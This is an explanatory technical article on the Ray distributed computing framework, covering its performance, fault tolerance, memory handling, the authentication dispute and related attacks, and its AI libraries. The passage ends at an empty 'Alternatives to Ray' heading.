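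A smaller test gives better evidence of Ray's flexibility than the group's 2017 prototype test, which hardly used it. The researchers repeatedly simulated a swinging pendulum, with runs of varying length. One version of the program worked in three rounds and waited for the slowest run in each, much as Spark does. The Ray version collected each result as it arrived. The two were equally fast on one processor, but on 256 Ray completed 4.03 million simulation steps a second, compared with 2.16 million for the other version. The researchers had written the slower version with MPI, an older scientific computing tool, and acknowledged that an expert could have avoided the waiting by writing a more complicated program. The test therefore shows how much waiting in rounds slows a program, but gives little evidence of whether Ray would beat carefully written MPI code.

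Specifying each task's hardware needs also saved money. For one reinforcement learning method, the team could run simulations on cheap machines without GPUs, which cut the cost to less than a quarter of the MPI version's.

Ray's developers have since replaced much of the design that produced these results. Wang, who worked on both versions, explains that every call in the 2018 design required several messages to the scheduler, the object store and the global control store. This was wasteful for calls to an actor, whose location was already known, and for small results that a worker could have sent back directly. That design also became unstable under heavy load.

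In version 1.0, workers began sending calls directly to each other, and the process that makes a call now keeps the records about its result. *Ownership* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement. Ray also no longer has the separate global scheduler of 2018, since any node can now suggest another node to run a task. Tasks, actors, `ray.get`, `ray.wait` and the shared-memory object store all remain, so the sample programs in the 2018 paper still look familiar. The figure of 1.8 million tasks a second is for the old design, so it isn't a measure of Ray's present speed.

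The 2026 benchmark results from khluu give 20,765 tasks a second with several programs submitting at once. The older figure of 1.8 million came from 100 nodes, which works out at 18,000 per node. The two tests are too different to show whether Ray has become faster or slower. The 2026 results give clearer evidence of a slowdown in the object store, where one program's write speed fell by 46% from the previous set of results, from 12.8 to 6.9 gigabytes a second.

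### How large a cluster can grow

The head node still runs a central service, now called the global control service. It tracks which nodes are working, starts and restarts actors, arranges placement groups, detects when the cluster needs more machines, and relays which CPUs and GPUs are free. Ray's *Best practices for deploying large clusters* suggests starting with eight CPUs and 32 gigabytes of memory for the head node, and a fast network connection because outgoing bandwidth is usually the main bottleneck. The guide also advises against running ordinary tasks on the head node. In the three-machine example, following that advice would leave 16 cores for tasks, so the 100 two-second tasks would take 14 seconds.

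A 2022 version of Ray's published list of tested sizes gives more than 250 nodes, 10,000 actors, 10,000 tasks running at once and 1,000 placement groups. The developers used trivial workloads for the node and actor figures. These test results do not show the size at which Ray fails. The advice on large clusters sets no maximum either, but it warns that each added machine eventually brings less benefit. Ray's documentation is partly out of date. In autumn 2026 it still referred readers to a 2022 white paper on version 2.0 for a full account of the internals.

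Lu reported in August 2026 that Ray could start 40,000 actors on a cluster of 10,000 nodes, which had been impossible a year earlier. With no jobs running on a cluster of that size, the main thread of the control service was 61% busy before the improvements and 38% busy by August. Reserving placement groups on 10,000 nodes had become 303 times faster.

Much of that last gain came from removing a safety measure. Every three seconds, it made the control service discard its own changes to the list of free resources and go back to the nodes' last reports. On a very large cluster, new reports arrived too slowly. The old ones dated from start-up, when every node was empty, so the service kept sending placement groups to full nodes. The safety measure was never needed for placement groups, because the control service reserves their resources itself and always gets confirmation of success or failure.

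Lu's tests measured how quickly Ray could reserve machines and start actors. They don't show that a training job on 10,000 nodes would run smoothly for weeks. Start-up time still matters, because one node's failure can force a training job to restart all its actors while thousands of expensive GPUs sit idle.

Keeping nodes up to date remains a weak point. When a node's free resources change, the control service has to inform all the others. If each of 10,000 nodes reports one change, the service has to send about 100 million updates. At the busiest times, Lu's team saw updates take around 200 seconds to arrive. Nodes working from old information send actors to machines that have no room, and the problem gets worse as the cluster fills up.

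Anyscale's engineers now plan to let only a few nodes make scheduling decisions, because most jobs don't need more. This partly reverses the 2018 design, which spread scheduling over the whole cluster to avoid a central bottleneck. They also want programs to manage most of the actors they use, a job the control service does now. The finished improvements went into the free version of Ray, with help from people at Google and ByteDance.

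## How Ray copes with failures, full memory and intruders

If each node fails once every thousand days on average, a cluster of 10,000 nodes loses about ten nodes a day, along with every result in their memory. Ray uses lineage to recompute the lost results. Storing each result on two nodes would also guard against these failures, but it would double the memory Ray needs and add network traffic, usually for no benefit.

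### Repeating lost work

A result's lineage consists of the call that produced it, the calls that produced that call's inputs, and so on back to the start. For the shrunken copy of beach.jpg, the lineage is little more than "run `shrink` on beach.jpg", while the picture may take up megabytes. If the node holding the picture fails, Ray runs `shrink` again on another node. If the inputs are gone too, Ray works back through the lineage until it finds data that survives, then reruns the tasks from there. Repeating a chain of ten two-second tasks would take 20 seconds if every intermediate result were gone, but only two seconds if the ninth result were still on a healthy node.

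Rerunning a task works only if the second run does no harm. `shrink` reads a file and returns a picture, so Ray can safely rerun it. A task that emails a customer would send the email twice. A task that picks photographs at random might return a different set the second time, after other tasks had already used the first. In their 2021 paper on ownership, Wang and colleagues assume that tasks are idempotent, meaning that repeating one has the same effect as running it once. Ray cannot check this, so the developer has to ensure it.

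The lineage also has to survive a failure. In the 2018 version of Ray, the global control store held it for the whole cluster. A central record makes recovery simple, but the system has to update it before each task starts, or the record may be wrong when a node fails. If a task lasts only a few milliseconds, waiting for the update takes up a large share of the total time.

Workers could instead update their records after the fact and handle failures among themselves. That avoids the wait but makes failures harder to recognise, because an object reference can exist before its value does. Suppose a worker on node 3 has a reference to the small photograph but no location for it. The worker should wait if `shrink` is still running, but waiting won't help if the node running `shrink` has died. It can't tell which has happened unless it can find out where the task went.

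Wang and colleagues solved this by making the worker that calls a task the owner of the reference it gets back. The owner tracks where the task is running, where the value is stored, how to recreate the value and whether anything still needs it. It keeps these records in its memory, so updating them adds little overhead. When tasks start further tasks, the program has many owners, which spreads the record-keeping across the cluster.

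### Two failures, worked through

Suppose the driver calls a task named `make_album`, which runs on node 1. `make_album` calls `shrink` and passes the result to `find_faces`. The worker running `make_album` owns both results, and partway through the job its records look like this:

| Result | How to make it | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Small photograph | `shrink("beach.jpg")` | In the object store on node 2 |
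| List of faces | `find_faces(small)` | Not ready; the task is on node 3 |

If node 2 fails before node 3 has copied the photograph, the worker on node 3 only has to check that the owner on node 1 is still running, and then wait. The owner looks up the call that made the photograph, `shrink`, and sends it to node 4 to run again. When the new copy is ready, the owner updates the location, node 3 fetches the photograph and `find_faces` goes ahead. `make_album` doesn't have to restart. If `shrink` takes two seconds, the failure causes a delay of about two seconds plus the time needed to detect it.

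Losing node 1 does more damage, because it held the only record of the photograph on node 2 and of `find_faces` on node 3. Ray stops `find_faces` and discards the photograph, even though the photograph is intact and `find_faces` may be running normally. Wang and colleagues call this policy fate-sharing. The driver called `make_album`, so it owns that task's result and still has a record of the call. It runs `make_album` again on node 4, and the new run calls `shrink` and `find_faces` from scratch.

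Fate-sharing discards finished work. If `make_album` had handled 9,000 of 10,000 photographs, Ray would have to redo all 9,000. Wang and colleagues accept this because they expect failures to be fairly rare. They also point out that the tasks holding a reference are often ones that the owner started, directly or indirectly, so the rerun recreates them anyway. The trade-off looks worse on a cluster that loses ten nodes a day. A developer can limit the lost work by giving ten `make_album` tasks 1,000 photographs each, or by saving progress to storage from time to time. The driver has no owner in the cluster, so if it dies, the program ends and someone has to restart it.

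The team tested the design by stabilising 60 shaky videos at once. Each step took milliseconds or tens of milliseconds and could depend on earlier frames. Ray with ownership had shorter delays than a version the team had modified to write its records to a central store, because each video had its own owner. Both versions were built on Ray, so the comparison isolates the effect of ownership well. But the test also favours ownership, because the work divides into 60 separate videos. If a single driver calls every task itself, it owns every result, and the records are as centralised as before.

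### Actors and the head node

Actors are harder to restore than tasks because their state may depend on everything they have done so far. The captioning actor is easy to restore because it never changes the model it loads. A new actor on another node can load the same model and repeat the unfinished calls. An actor that has adjusted a model 10,000 times is much harder to restore. To rebuild it from lineage, Ray would have to record all 10,000 calls and rerun them in the same order. Even then, the result might differ, for example if some calls used random numbers.

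Wang and colleagues therefore apply their method only to actors whose state never changes, is temporary, or is something the program can save and reload. In practice, the developer of a long-running actor has to save its state at intervals. If the actor saves after every 100 calls, it loses at most 100 calls of work when it fails. Ray doesn't restart a dead actor unless the developer has configured it to.

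If the head node dies, the whole cluster fails, even if the other machines are healthy, because by default the control service keeps its records only in that node's memory. An operator can avoid this by storing these records in Redis, a separate database, where a replacement service can read them. Running tasks and actors can then continue while the control service is down, but the program can't start new actors until the service is back.

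### Freeing memory and spilling to disk

The owner of a result also decides when to delete it, by counting the references to it. In the captioning program, Ray has to keep the small photograph as long as the variable `small` exists or an unfinished task needs it. When the count reaches zero, Ray frees the space. Ray also shuts down an actor once no references to it remain.

Counting references becomes harder when a process passes one on without fetching the value. Wang and colleagues give the example of an image-recognition service where an actor called the router decides which copy of the model handles each picture. The router receives and forwards only references, so the pictures don't pass through it and slow it down. But any process that receives a reference may keep it or pass it on again. The team calls such a process a borrower, and Ray can't delete the picture until the last borrower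 has finished with it.

Programs can also run out of memory by keeping references they no longer need. If a driver holds a list of references to a million one-megabyte photographs, Ray can't delete any of the photographs, which together take up a terabyte. The developer can drop references as the program finishes with them. *Exoshuffle* (2022) describes another remedy, using the wait function to limit how many tasks are in progress at once.

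When the object store fills up with results that are still in use, Ray spills some of them to disk and reads them back when a task needs them. The program doesn't have to change, but it may run more slowly because disks are slower than memory.

Sorting a very large dataset tests this. The work is like 40 teachers putting all their exam papers into one alphabetical order. Each teacher sorts their own pile, splits it into 40 parts by surname, keeps one part and gives one to each of the other teachers. Each then merges their 40 parts. No one can finish merging until everyone has sorted their original pile, so all the papers have to be stored in the meantime. Engineers call this exchange a shuffle. Spark and Hadoop each have a built-in shuffle system, whereas Exoshuffle runs as an ordinary program on top of Ray.

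*Exoshuffle-CloudSort* (Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes using Ray to sort 100 terabytes of data on 40 machines rented from Amazon. The authors' program decided which tasks to run, and Ray ran them, moved the data and handled recovery from failures. The job took 5,378 seconds, just under an hour and a half, and cost $97 on average. Machines of that type have 128 gigabytes of memory each, so the dataset was nearly twenty times the combined memory of all 40.

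The CloudSort benchmark measures how cheaply a program can sort 100 terabytes on a public cloud. The Ray program set a record of $0.97 a terabyte in 2022. The previous record, according to *Exoshuffle*, was $1.44 in 2016, or $1.15 at 2022 prices. The saving was 33%, or about 16% after adjusting for the fall in cloud prices. The team competed in the Indy category, which allows programs tailored to the benchmark's fixed record format. The result is good evidence that Ray can handle far more data than fits in memory at a competitive cost, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary developer could expect, because several of the program's developers had also built Ray.

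Spilling helps only with results in the object store. A worker's own variables are in ordinary memory, and Ray can't move those to disk. If the tasks on a node use more memory than the developer expected, Linux eventually kills a process to free some. That process might be the raylet, and the node would then drop out of the cluster. Ray therefore runs a memory monitor that tries to kill a worker before that happens. Ray can retry the worker's task, perhaps when the node is less crowded. A task that needs more memory than any node has will keep failing until the developer divides it into smaller pieces.

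An operator can reserve memory for Ray's own processes. Since a July 2026 update, the monitor has logged an error when those processes exceed the reserve, with advice to enlarge it, according to NewReleases' *ray-project/ray ray-2.56.1*.

### The dispute over missing authentication

These safeguards deal with accidents, and they are enough only if everyone who can reach the cluster is trustworthy. Ray's developers intended it for private networks. Its job interface lets users send programs to a cluster over the network. For years Ray had no built-in way to check who those users were, so anyone who could reach the interface could run any code on the cluster.

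In November 2023, security researchers published five reports about Ray in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. One, CVE-2023-48022, concerned Ray's lack of authentication. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the vulnerability's severity as 9.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2023-48022*.

Anyscale replied on 30 November in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had already fixed the other four problems, but it described them as bugs rather than vulnerabilities, because Ray exists to run code that users send it. Anyone able to send a request to Ray's dashboard, the web page for monitoring and controlling a cluster, could already run code by design, so a bug that let them run code gave them no new power. Anyscale said the lack of authentication was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug", and that operators had to keep untrusted machines away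 from the cluster.

Anyscale had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on it too much and fail to secure their networks. It accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add the feature in a future release as an extra layer of defence. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022*, the official entry, still includes Anyscale's position that the report is "irrelevant", and OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, still marks the vulnerability as disputed.

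Anyscale was right that a password would not make it safe to put a cluster on the open internet. But its worry that a password would give users a false sense of security is a less convincing reason to have none at all. Without a password, one mistake in the network settings could give a stranger control of every machine in the cluster, and many of Ray's users were machine learning developers rather than network specialists.

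### The attacks of 2024 and 2025

Attackers soon exploited such mistakes. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe two campaigns uncovered by their employer, the security company Oligo. Oligo reported the earlier one in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. The company had seen attacks dating back to late 2023 and found that intruders had taken over thousands of Ray servers, which they used to mine cryptocurrency. The intruders also stole passwords and data from AI projects. Oligo called ShadowRay the first known campaign to exploit AI workloads outside a laboratory.

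Anyscale did not regard the missing authentication as a flaw, so operators had no corrected version to install. On 27 March, in its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024), it did announce a tool for checking whether a cluster was exposed by accident.

Different attackers ran the campaign that Oligo found in early November 2025, and they may have been active since September 2024. They too mined cryptocurrency, and they looked for clusters with powerful Nvidia A100 GPUs, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. Once inside a cluster, they used Ray's own scheduling to spread their program to every node. To delay detection, they left some processing capacity free and disguised their programs. Several criminal groups competed for the same machines and shut down one another's mining software. Some of the attack code contained needless explanatory comments, so Lumelsky and Elbaz believe that a language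 model wrote it, which is plausible but hard to prove.

The attackers distributed their software through GitLab, a site where developers store and share code. GitLab removed their account on 5 November after Oligo reported it. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub, a similar site. When the software was taken down there a week later, they put up another copy the same day.

Lumelsky and Elbaz's most noticed figure was more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when the problem was first discovered. They had confirmed only some of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, and others were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The growth is also uncertain, because a caption in the same article puts it at tenfold, which would imply a starting point of about 20,000. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it gains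 from alarming numbers. However, the campaign itself is well documented, and Lumelsky and Elbaz said explicitly that it did not involve Anyscale's paid products.

### Token authentication

Anyscale took about two years to deliver on its 2023 promise. Ray 2.52.0 introduced token authentication, under which a cluster accepts only requests with a secret token that all its nodes and users share. It was optional at first, and Ray's *Token Authentication* lists "disabled" as the default setting.

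The same version fixed a separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which attackers could exploit even on a machine that was not exposed to the public internet. A developer running Ray on a laptop could be attacked by opening a malicious website or a page with a compromised advertisement, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). The developer's browser then passed the attacker's commands to Ray. Ray had a check meant to block requests from browsers, but attackers could get around it.

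Researchers disclosed the flaw in November 2025, and attackers were using it by the following summer. On 17 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under attack. Federal agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it, one of the shortest deadlines CISA sets, as The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch after a flaw in the Ray AI* notes.

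Ray 2.59, released on 2 October 2026, turned on token authentication by default for local clusters, such as one on a developer's laptop. According to Ray's guide, a program that starts its own local cluster now creates a token automatically. When a developer starts a head node by hand, Ray uses a token if it finds one. Otherwise, it starts without authentication and prints a warning.

Version 2.61 is due to extend default authentication to every cluster. According to Ray's development documentation, a head node without a token will not start unless the operator has turned authentication off. In late November 2026, the newest version on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, was Ray 2.60.1. So a company setting up a cluster of several machines still had to arrange authentication itself, unless it used a hosted service such as Anyscale's.

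The token never expires, and Ray stores it in an unencrypted file by default. Anyone listening in on an unencrypted connection can read it, so the guide still warns against putting a cluster on the internet without encryption. Anyscale explains that some traffic within a node, including access to the object store, needs no token. People who share a machine therefore still have to trust one another.

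The new default also protects only users who update Ray. Pepy, a site that counts downloads of Python packages, listed 2.56.1 and 2.55.1 as the most downloaded versions of Ray over the three months to early October 2026, with 14% and about 10% of the total. Both versions support tokens, but neither turns them on by default. Automated testing systems inflate these counts, so they only roughly indicate which versions people are running.

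## Ray's libraries for AI work

Developers can build a whole AI system from tasks and actors, but Ray comes with five libraries that save them much of the work. Each library starts and manages the tasks and actors for one kind of job:

| Library | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Data | A large dataset and the steps to apply to it | A processed dataset, or a stream of data for training |
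| Ray Train | A training function, data and a number of workers | A trained model |
| Ray Tune | A training function and ranges of settings to try | The settings that worked best |
| Ray Serve | A model and requests from users | The model's replies |
| RLlib | A simulated environment and a learning algorithm | A trained policy for choosing actions |

The libraries can share a cluster, so a program can prepare data with Ray Data while Ray Train is already using the first results.

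### Ray Data

Captioning a large collection of photographs involves two kinds of work. CPUs can read the files and shrink the pictures, while the captioning model needs GPUs. With Ray Data, the developer lists the steps in order:

```python
photos = ray.data.read_images("photos/")
small = photos.map(shrink_photo)
captions = small.map_batches(
    Captioner,
    num_gpus=1,
    compute=ray.data.ActorPoolStrategy(size=10),
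)
captions.write_parquet("captions/")
```

`shrink_photo` and `Captioner` stand for the developer's own code. Ray Data runs `shrink_photo` as tasks and `Captioner` on ten actors, each with one GPU. Processing starts only at the last line, which saves the captions to files.

Suppose a program has to shrink 1.2 million photographs on CPUs and then caption them on GPUs. If each step handles 200 photographs a second, each takes 100 minutes. If the program shrinks every photograph before it captions the first, the job takes 200 minutes, the GPUs are idle for the first 100, and the shrunken photographs take up 600 gigabytes at half a megabyte each. Ray Data runs both steps at once on different photographs, so the job takes little more than 100 minutes and needs to hold only a small part of the collection in memory.

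If the CPUs manage only 100 photographs a second, the job takes 200 minutes even with streaming, because the GPUs keep running out of work. The developer can fix this by adding cheap machines without GPUs. A program that prepares data only on its GPU machines is limited to the CPUs in those machines.

Ray Data moves the photographs between steps in blocks, which are groups of rows totaling roughly 1 to 128 megabytes. Smaller blocks reach the GPUs sooner but require more tasks and messages. According to Ray's guide to the library's internals, Ray Data splits any block larger than 192 megabytes. It can't split a single row, so a block containing one very large photograph can exceed that limit.

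A part of the program called the executor selects which step gets more work. It waits for finished blocks, moves them into a queue and finds steps that have input waiting and free hardware. If several steps qualify, it selects the one with the shortest queue of finished output. When captioning falls behind and shrunken photographs pile up, the executor starts no new shrinking tasks until the GPUs catch up, which engineers call backpressure.

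The executor handles only references, so the photographs don't pass through it. By default, Ray reserves 30% of each node's memory for the object store, which holds the blocks, and 10% for its own processes and other system needs. On a node with 128 gigabytes, that leaves about 77 gigabytes for the developer's functions. If too many blocks accumulate, Ray moves some to disk, so a badly balanced job is more likely to run out of disk space than memory.

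This design combines the short, repeatable tasks of batch systems such as Spark with the continuous flow of stream systems such as Apache Flink. Stream systems run each step in long-running processes and have to save and restore the state of those processes. If a node fails in Ray Data, Ray can recreate the lost blocks from lineage while other blocks continue through the pipeline. Ray Data can also change the number of blocks partway through, which helps when a step produces far more data than expected.

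The job still has to restart if the process running the executor dies. According to Ray's release notes, version 2.54 added checkpointing to Ray Data, so a restarted job can continue from saved progress.

Sorting a dataset or grouping its rows doesn't fit this steady flow, because it requires a shuffle, an exchange of data between nodes, which Exoshuffle ran through Ray's object store. By default, Ray Data now writes the data directly to files on each node's disk, and a small server on the node sends the other nodes the parts they need. Only short records of the data's location go through the object store. This keeps a large shuffle from crowding out the rest of the pipeline, although a small one may run faster in memory.

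Ray Data's speed is hard to judge from older tests because the library is still changing. In the summer of 2026, the PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* announced that version 2.57 would include a new engine for Ray Data.

### Processing text with vLLM

For language models, Ray Data usually relies on an inference engine to generate text. The engine loads the model into GPU memory and processes many requests at once. vLLM, one of the most widely used engines, is free software that also began at Berkeley and now belongs to the PyTorch Foundation.

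A company might use the two together to summarise a million customer reviews. Ray's *Working with LLMs* describes the stages of such a job. CPUs turn each review into a prompt and then into tokens, the words and parts of words that the model reads. vLLM produces new tokens on the GPUs, and CPUs turn these into text. Each stage has its own group of actors, so the developer can add actors to a slow stage without changing the others. The main setting is the number of copies of the vLLM engine. If it is set to ten, Ray Data starts with one copy and adds up to nine more as needed.

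Ray Data uses vLLM's asynchronous engine, which accepts new prompts as earlier answers finish. Without this, differences in answer length can leave GPUs underused. Suppose Ray Data sent an engine 32 prompts and waited for all the answers before sending more. If 31 answers were 50 tokens long and one was 2,000, the engine would spend the last 1,950 of its 2,000 steps on that single answer, when it could be generating dozens of others at almost the same speed.

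Anyscale's *Ray Data LLM enables 2x throughput over vLLM’s synchronous LLM engine* measured the benefit with a small language model and a mix of short and long answers. The gain grew as the long answers became longer and more varied. But Anyscale compared Ray Data with vLLM's synchronous engine, and developers can use the asynchronous one without Ray. The doubling therefore shows how much throughput is lost by waiting for whole batches, not how much Ray adds to the asynchronous engine.

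Ray makes a long job easier to manage. If an engine crashes, Ray replaces it and retries the unfinished batch. If one prompt is too long for the model, Ray Data records the error beside that row and continues with the rest.

### Ray Train and Ray Tune

Ray Train runs a copy of an ordinary PyTorch training function on each of several workers. PyTorch, the most common free software for building and training AI models, still does the mathematics. Ray Train starts the workers, connects them to one another and supplies them with data.

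Suppose four workers train a model on batches of 256 photographs. In the simplest arrangement, each worker has a full copy of the model and takes 64 photographs from each batch. It calculates how the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, should change to reduce the model's errors on those 64. The workers then average their results and all make the same change, so the four copies stay identical. According to Ray's introductory course, only one worker saves the model at intervals, because the others would save the same thing.

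When a model is too large for one GPU, each worker holds only part of it. Each worker then has to save its own part, as Ray's *Saving and Loading Checkpoints* explains. If a worker fails, Ray Train restarts the job from the last saved version.

Ray Train can also read from Ray Data while training. An actor divides the stream of blocks among the workers, and each worker fetches its next few batches while it trains on the current one. Otherwise, the GPUs would sit idle at every step until the next batch arrived over the network.

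Ray Tune repeats training with different settings to find which work best. These settings, called hyperparameters, aren't learned during training and include how much to change the model after each batch. The developer supplies a range for each setting and a measure of success. Tune then runs many trials in parallel and reports the results.

Most of the saving comes from stopping poor trials early. Suppose a developer wants to compare 64 combinations of settings, and full training takes 16 passes through the data. Training them all to the end takes 1,024 passes. Tune could give each combination one pass, continue the best 16 up to four passes and then continue the best four up to 16. That takes 160 passes in all:

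64 × 1 + 16 × 3 + 4 × 12 = 160

Tune may discard a combination that starts slowly but would have performed best. ASHA, a common method, decides which combinations to discard as results come in, so machines don't sit idle while the slowest trial finishes its first pass.

A job that uses Tune and Ray Data together can hang because, by default, Tune tries to use every CPU in the cluster. If four trials occupy all four CPUs of a small cluster and each is waiting for Ray Data to load something, Ray Data has no CPU to load it with. Limiting Tune to three trials at once solves the problem by leaving one CPU free for Ray Data.

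### Ray Serve

Ray Serve runs models that have to answer requests as they arrive, such as the model behind a chatbot. A developer wraps the model in a Python class, and Ray Serve starts one or more copies, called replicas. Each replica is an actor. Ray Serve sends each request to one replica and can start more replicas when traffic rises. If a replica can handle 64 requests at once, Ray's *Architecture overview* suggests aiming for about 48, which leaves room for extra requests while Ray Serve starts another replica.

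Several kinds of model can work together. A photo service might send each picture to a small model that detects faces, then send some of the pictures to a larger model for captions. Each model has its own replicas and can scale separately.

For a language model, each replica starts a vLLM engine that may need several GPUs. vLLM can split the model across them in two ways. Tensor parallelism divides the calculation inside each layer, so the GPUs must exchange partial results constantly. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a different set of layers, and a group passes its output to the next only after finishing its own layers. On two nodes with eight GPUs each, developers usually put half the layers on each node and divide each layer among that node's eight GPUs. Ray Serve reserves all 16 GPUs with a placement group before it starts the engine.

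Ray Serve can also choose a replica based on the text it has already processed. An engine keeps its intermediate results for that text so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. A follow-up request to a coding assistant repeats most of the conversation so far, so sending it to the same replica can avoid most of the reading. Ray's *Serving patterns* describes another option, which is to use separate replicas for reading prompts and writing answers. The two tasks use a GPU differently because reading handles many tokens at once, while writing produces one at a time.

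Ray Serve was rather slow at this work for a long time. Anyscale has acknowledged that some users who needed quick replies had trouble with it at scale. One cause was a Python process between the users and the model. It chose a replica for each request and also forwarded every token of every answer, and it couldn't keep up under heavy traffic.

In June 2026 Anyscale and Google announced a redesign in which the Python process still chooses the replica, but HAProxy, a fast free program for distributing network traffic, connects to it directly. Anyscale's *High Performance Distributed Inference with Ray Serve LLM* reports 4.4 times as many requests a second when prompts were long and answers short, and 24.8 times as many when answers were long. The gain was larger with long answers because the Python process previously had many more tokens to forward.

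The 24.8-fold gain overstates Ray's progress. Earlier versions grouped tokens to reduce the load on the Python process, but Anyscale turned this off for both sides of the comparison, so users who had it on were already getting better performance than the baseline. The models were also very small. This suits a test of overhead but exaggerates the gain most users would notice, because a large model spends more time on the GPU for each token.

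Anyscale's more useful comparison is with vllm-router, a separate program that distributes requests among vLLM engines. Ray Serve handled as many requests a second as vllm-router at every level of traffic tested. With 256 requests in progress and long prompts, Ray Serve returned the first token after 355 milliseconds on average, compared with 389 for vllm-router. So Ray Serve has caught up with a good specialised tool but has not clearly overtaken it. Google's *Scaling Ray Serve LLM on GKE* (Peterson and Eicher, 2026) also found performance close to that of vLLM without Ray Serve, on newer GPUs and with a different small model. Eicher works for Anyscale, so this isn't independent confirmation. Ray's *Direct streaming* still labels the fast path experimental.

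The same redesign changed how vLLM uses Ray to spread one model over several GPUs. The GPU workers are still Ray actors, but vLLM now sends them instructions through its own message queues, and they exchange data using NCCL, Nvidia's software for communication between GPUs. Ray places and starts the workers but no longer carries their traffic. Ray Data's developers have similarly kept Ray for coordinating shuffles and moved the heaviest data transfers to specialised software.

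### Reinforcement learning with RLlib and newer frameworks

RLlib is the library closest to Ray's original purpose. The developer supplies an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot, and picks a learning algorithm. RLlib starts actors that try out a policy in copies of the environment, and a learner that improves the policy between rounds. *Ray 2.5 features training and serving for LLMs* (Liaw and Damji, 2023) announced that RLlib could spread the learning over several GPUs.

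A policy for an Atari game is small enough to play the game on CPUs. A language model needs GPUs both to generate attempts and to train on them, and the two jobs use different software. Developers have therefore written separate frameworks for language models, including verl and OpenRLHF, which use Ray's actors directly instead of RLlib.

In these frameworks, each training step begins with inference engines writing several answers to each prompt in a set. A program or another model then scores the answers, for example by checking the solution to a mathematics problem or running tests on code. Training workers adjust the language model so that the better answers become more likely, then copy the new weights to the inference engines.

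OpenRLHF uses vLLM to generate the answers and DeepSpeed, a library that splits training among GPUs, to train the model on them. With verl, developers can choose between vLLM and a similar engine called SGLang, and between two training libraries, FSDP and Megatron-LM, according to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Ray reserves the GPUs, starts an actor for each part and lets a single Python program coordinate the actors. Adding a second scoring model takes another group of actors and a few more lines in the main program.

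Nishihara and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that "nearly every open-source RL framework for post-training LLMs" was built on Ray. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. They have an interest in making this claim, but verl and OpenRLHF are two of the best-known examples, and OpenRLHF's creators call it "Ray-based" in the title of their paper. Not every post-training system uses Ray, however. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes one that uses only PyTorch and runs on up to thousands of GPUs.

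### Dividing twelve GPUs

Developers of these frameworks have to decide which GPUs write answers and which do the training. Suppose a cluster has 12 GPUs, and each step needs 720 GPU-seconds of generation and 360 of training. A GPU-second is one GPU working for one second. If the work divides evenly, the main options compare like this:

| Layout | Generation | Training | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
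| All 12 GPUs generate, then all 12 train | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 90 seconds plus switching |
| 8 generate, then 4 train | 90 seconds | 90 seconds | 180 seconds |
| 8 generate while 4 train | 90 seconds | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 6 generate while 6 train | 120 seconds | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |

Sharing all 12 GPUs keeps each one busy except while it switches between generation and training. A GPU's memory rarely has room for everything both jobs need, so the program has to move data out and load other data. If switching adds ten seconds to each step, 1,000 steps take nearly 28 hours instead of 25.

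The 8/4 split avoids switching, but it reaches 90 seconds only if both groups work at the same time. While four GPUs train on one set of answers, the other eight generate the next set using the old weights. Training on answers from a slightly outdated model can be less effective, and the problem gets worse as the weights get older.

With a 6/6 split, the training GPUs finish in 60 seconds and then wait another 60 for answers, so they are idle half the time. The step takes a third longer than with the 8/4 split. Ray makes it easy to reserve either combination, but the developer or the framework has to find the right ratio by measuring how long generation and training take.

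In practice, reinforcement learning often needs more generation than this example. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation took up to 83.1% of the total time when training models to reason. If all of that work could be divided evenly across 12 GPUs, the best split would be about ten for generation and two for everything else.

Their measurements also show that the work doesn't divide evenly. On some tasks, the longest 1% of answers each had ten times as many tokens as a typical answer. In the 12-GPU example, one answer that takes 150 seconds to write would delay a step that should have taken 90 seconds. More GPUs wouldn't help much, because the model has to finish each token before starting the next.

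One response is to let the inference engines use weights that are several steps old, so that a slow answer holds up less of the work. But Sheng and colleagues warn that this can slow the model's learning, and the best limit on the weights' age changes during training as answers become longer or shorter. Another response is to interrupt unfinished answers and continue them with new weights. The engines must then reprocess the text written so far, and different versions of the model write parts of the same answer.

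Laminar lets each inference engine fetch new weights whenever it is ready, from separate processes that keep a copy in ordinary memory, so the training GPUs don't have to stop. It also moves slow answers onto fewer engines. A GPU can produce the next token for 64 answers in nearly the same time as for fewer than eight, so if eight engines each have four unfinished answers, one engine can take all 32. The other seven can then load the new weights and start other answers.

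On a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, Laminar trained up to 5.48 times as fast as existing systems. That was the best of several comparisons, so most users should expect a smaller speedup. Sheng also led the work on HybridFlow, the design behind verl, so the team is less likely to have set up the older systems badly. The comparison concerns when each GPU gets new work and new weights. Ray can run several of these layouts, so the results provide little evidence for or against it.

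Other researchers have tried to keep both groups of GPUs busy without using outdated weights. The training GPUs can start on the first finished answers while the rest are still in progress, and update the model only after the last one. In the 8/4 example, a step could then take only a little longer than 90 seconds if the answers arrived steadily. *RolloutPipe* (2026) and *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) both overlap generation and training while using only answers from the current model. *Periodic Asynchrony* also lets developers adjust the ratio of generation to training for each type of hardware.

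*Ray Summit 2026* (Philip Wang, 2026), Anyscale's account of its annual conference, reports that Nvidia gained 13% in speed by placing actors that communicate often on closely connected GPUs. Ray's developers are also working on faster ways to copy weights to vLLM.

### Alternatives to Ray

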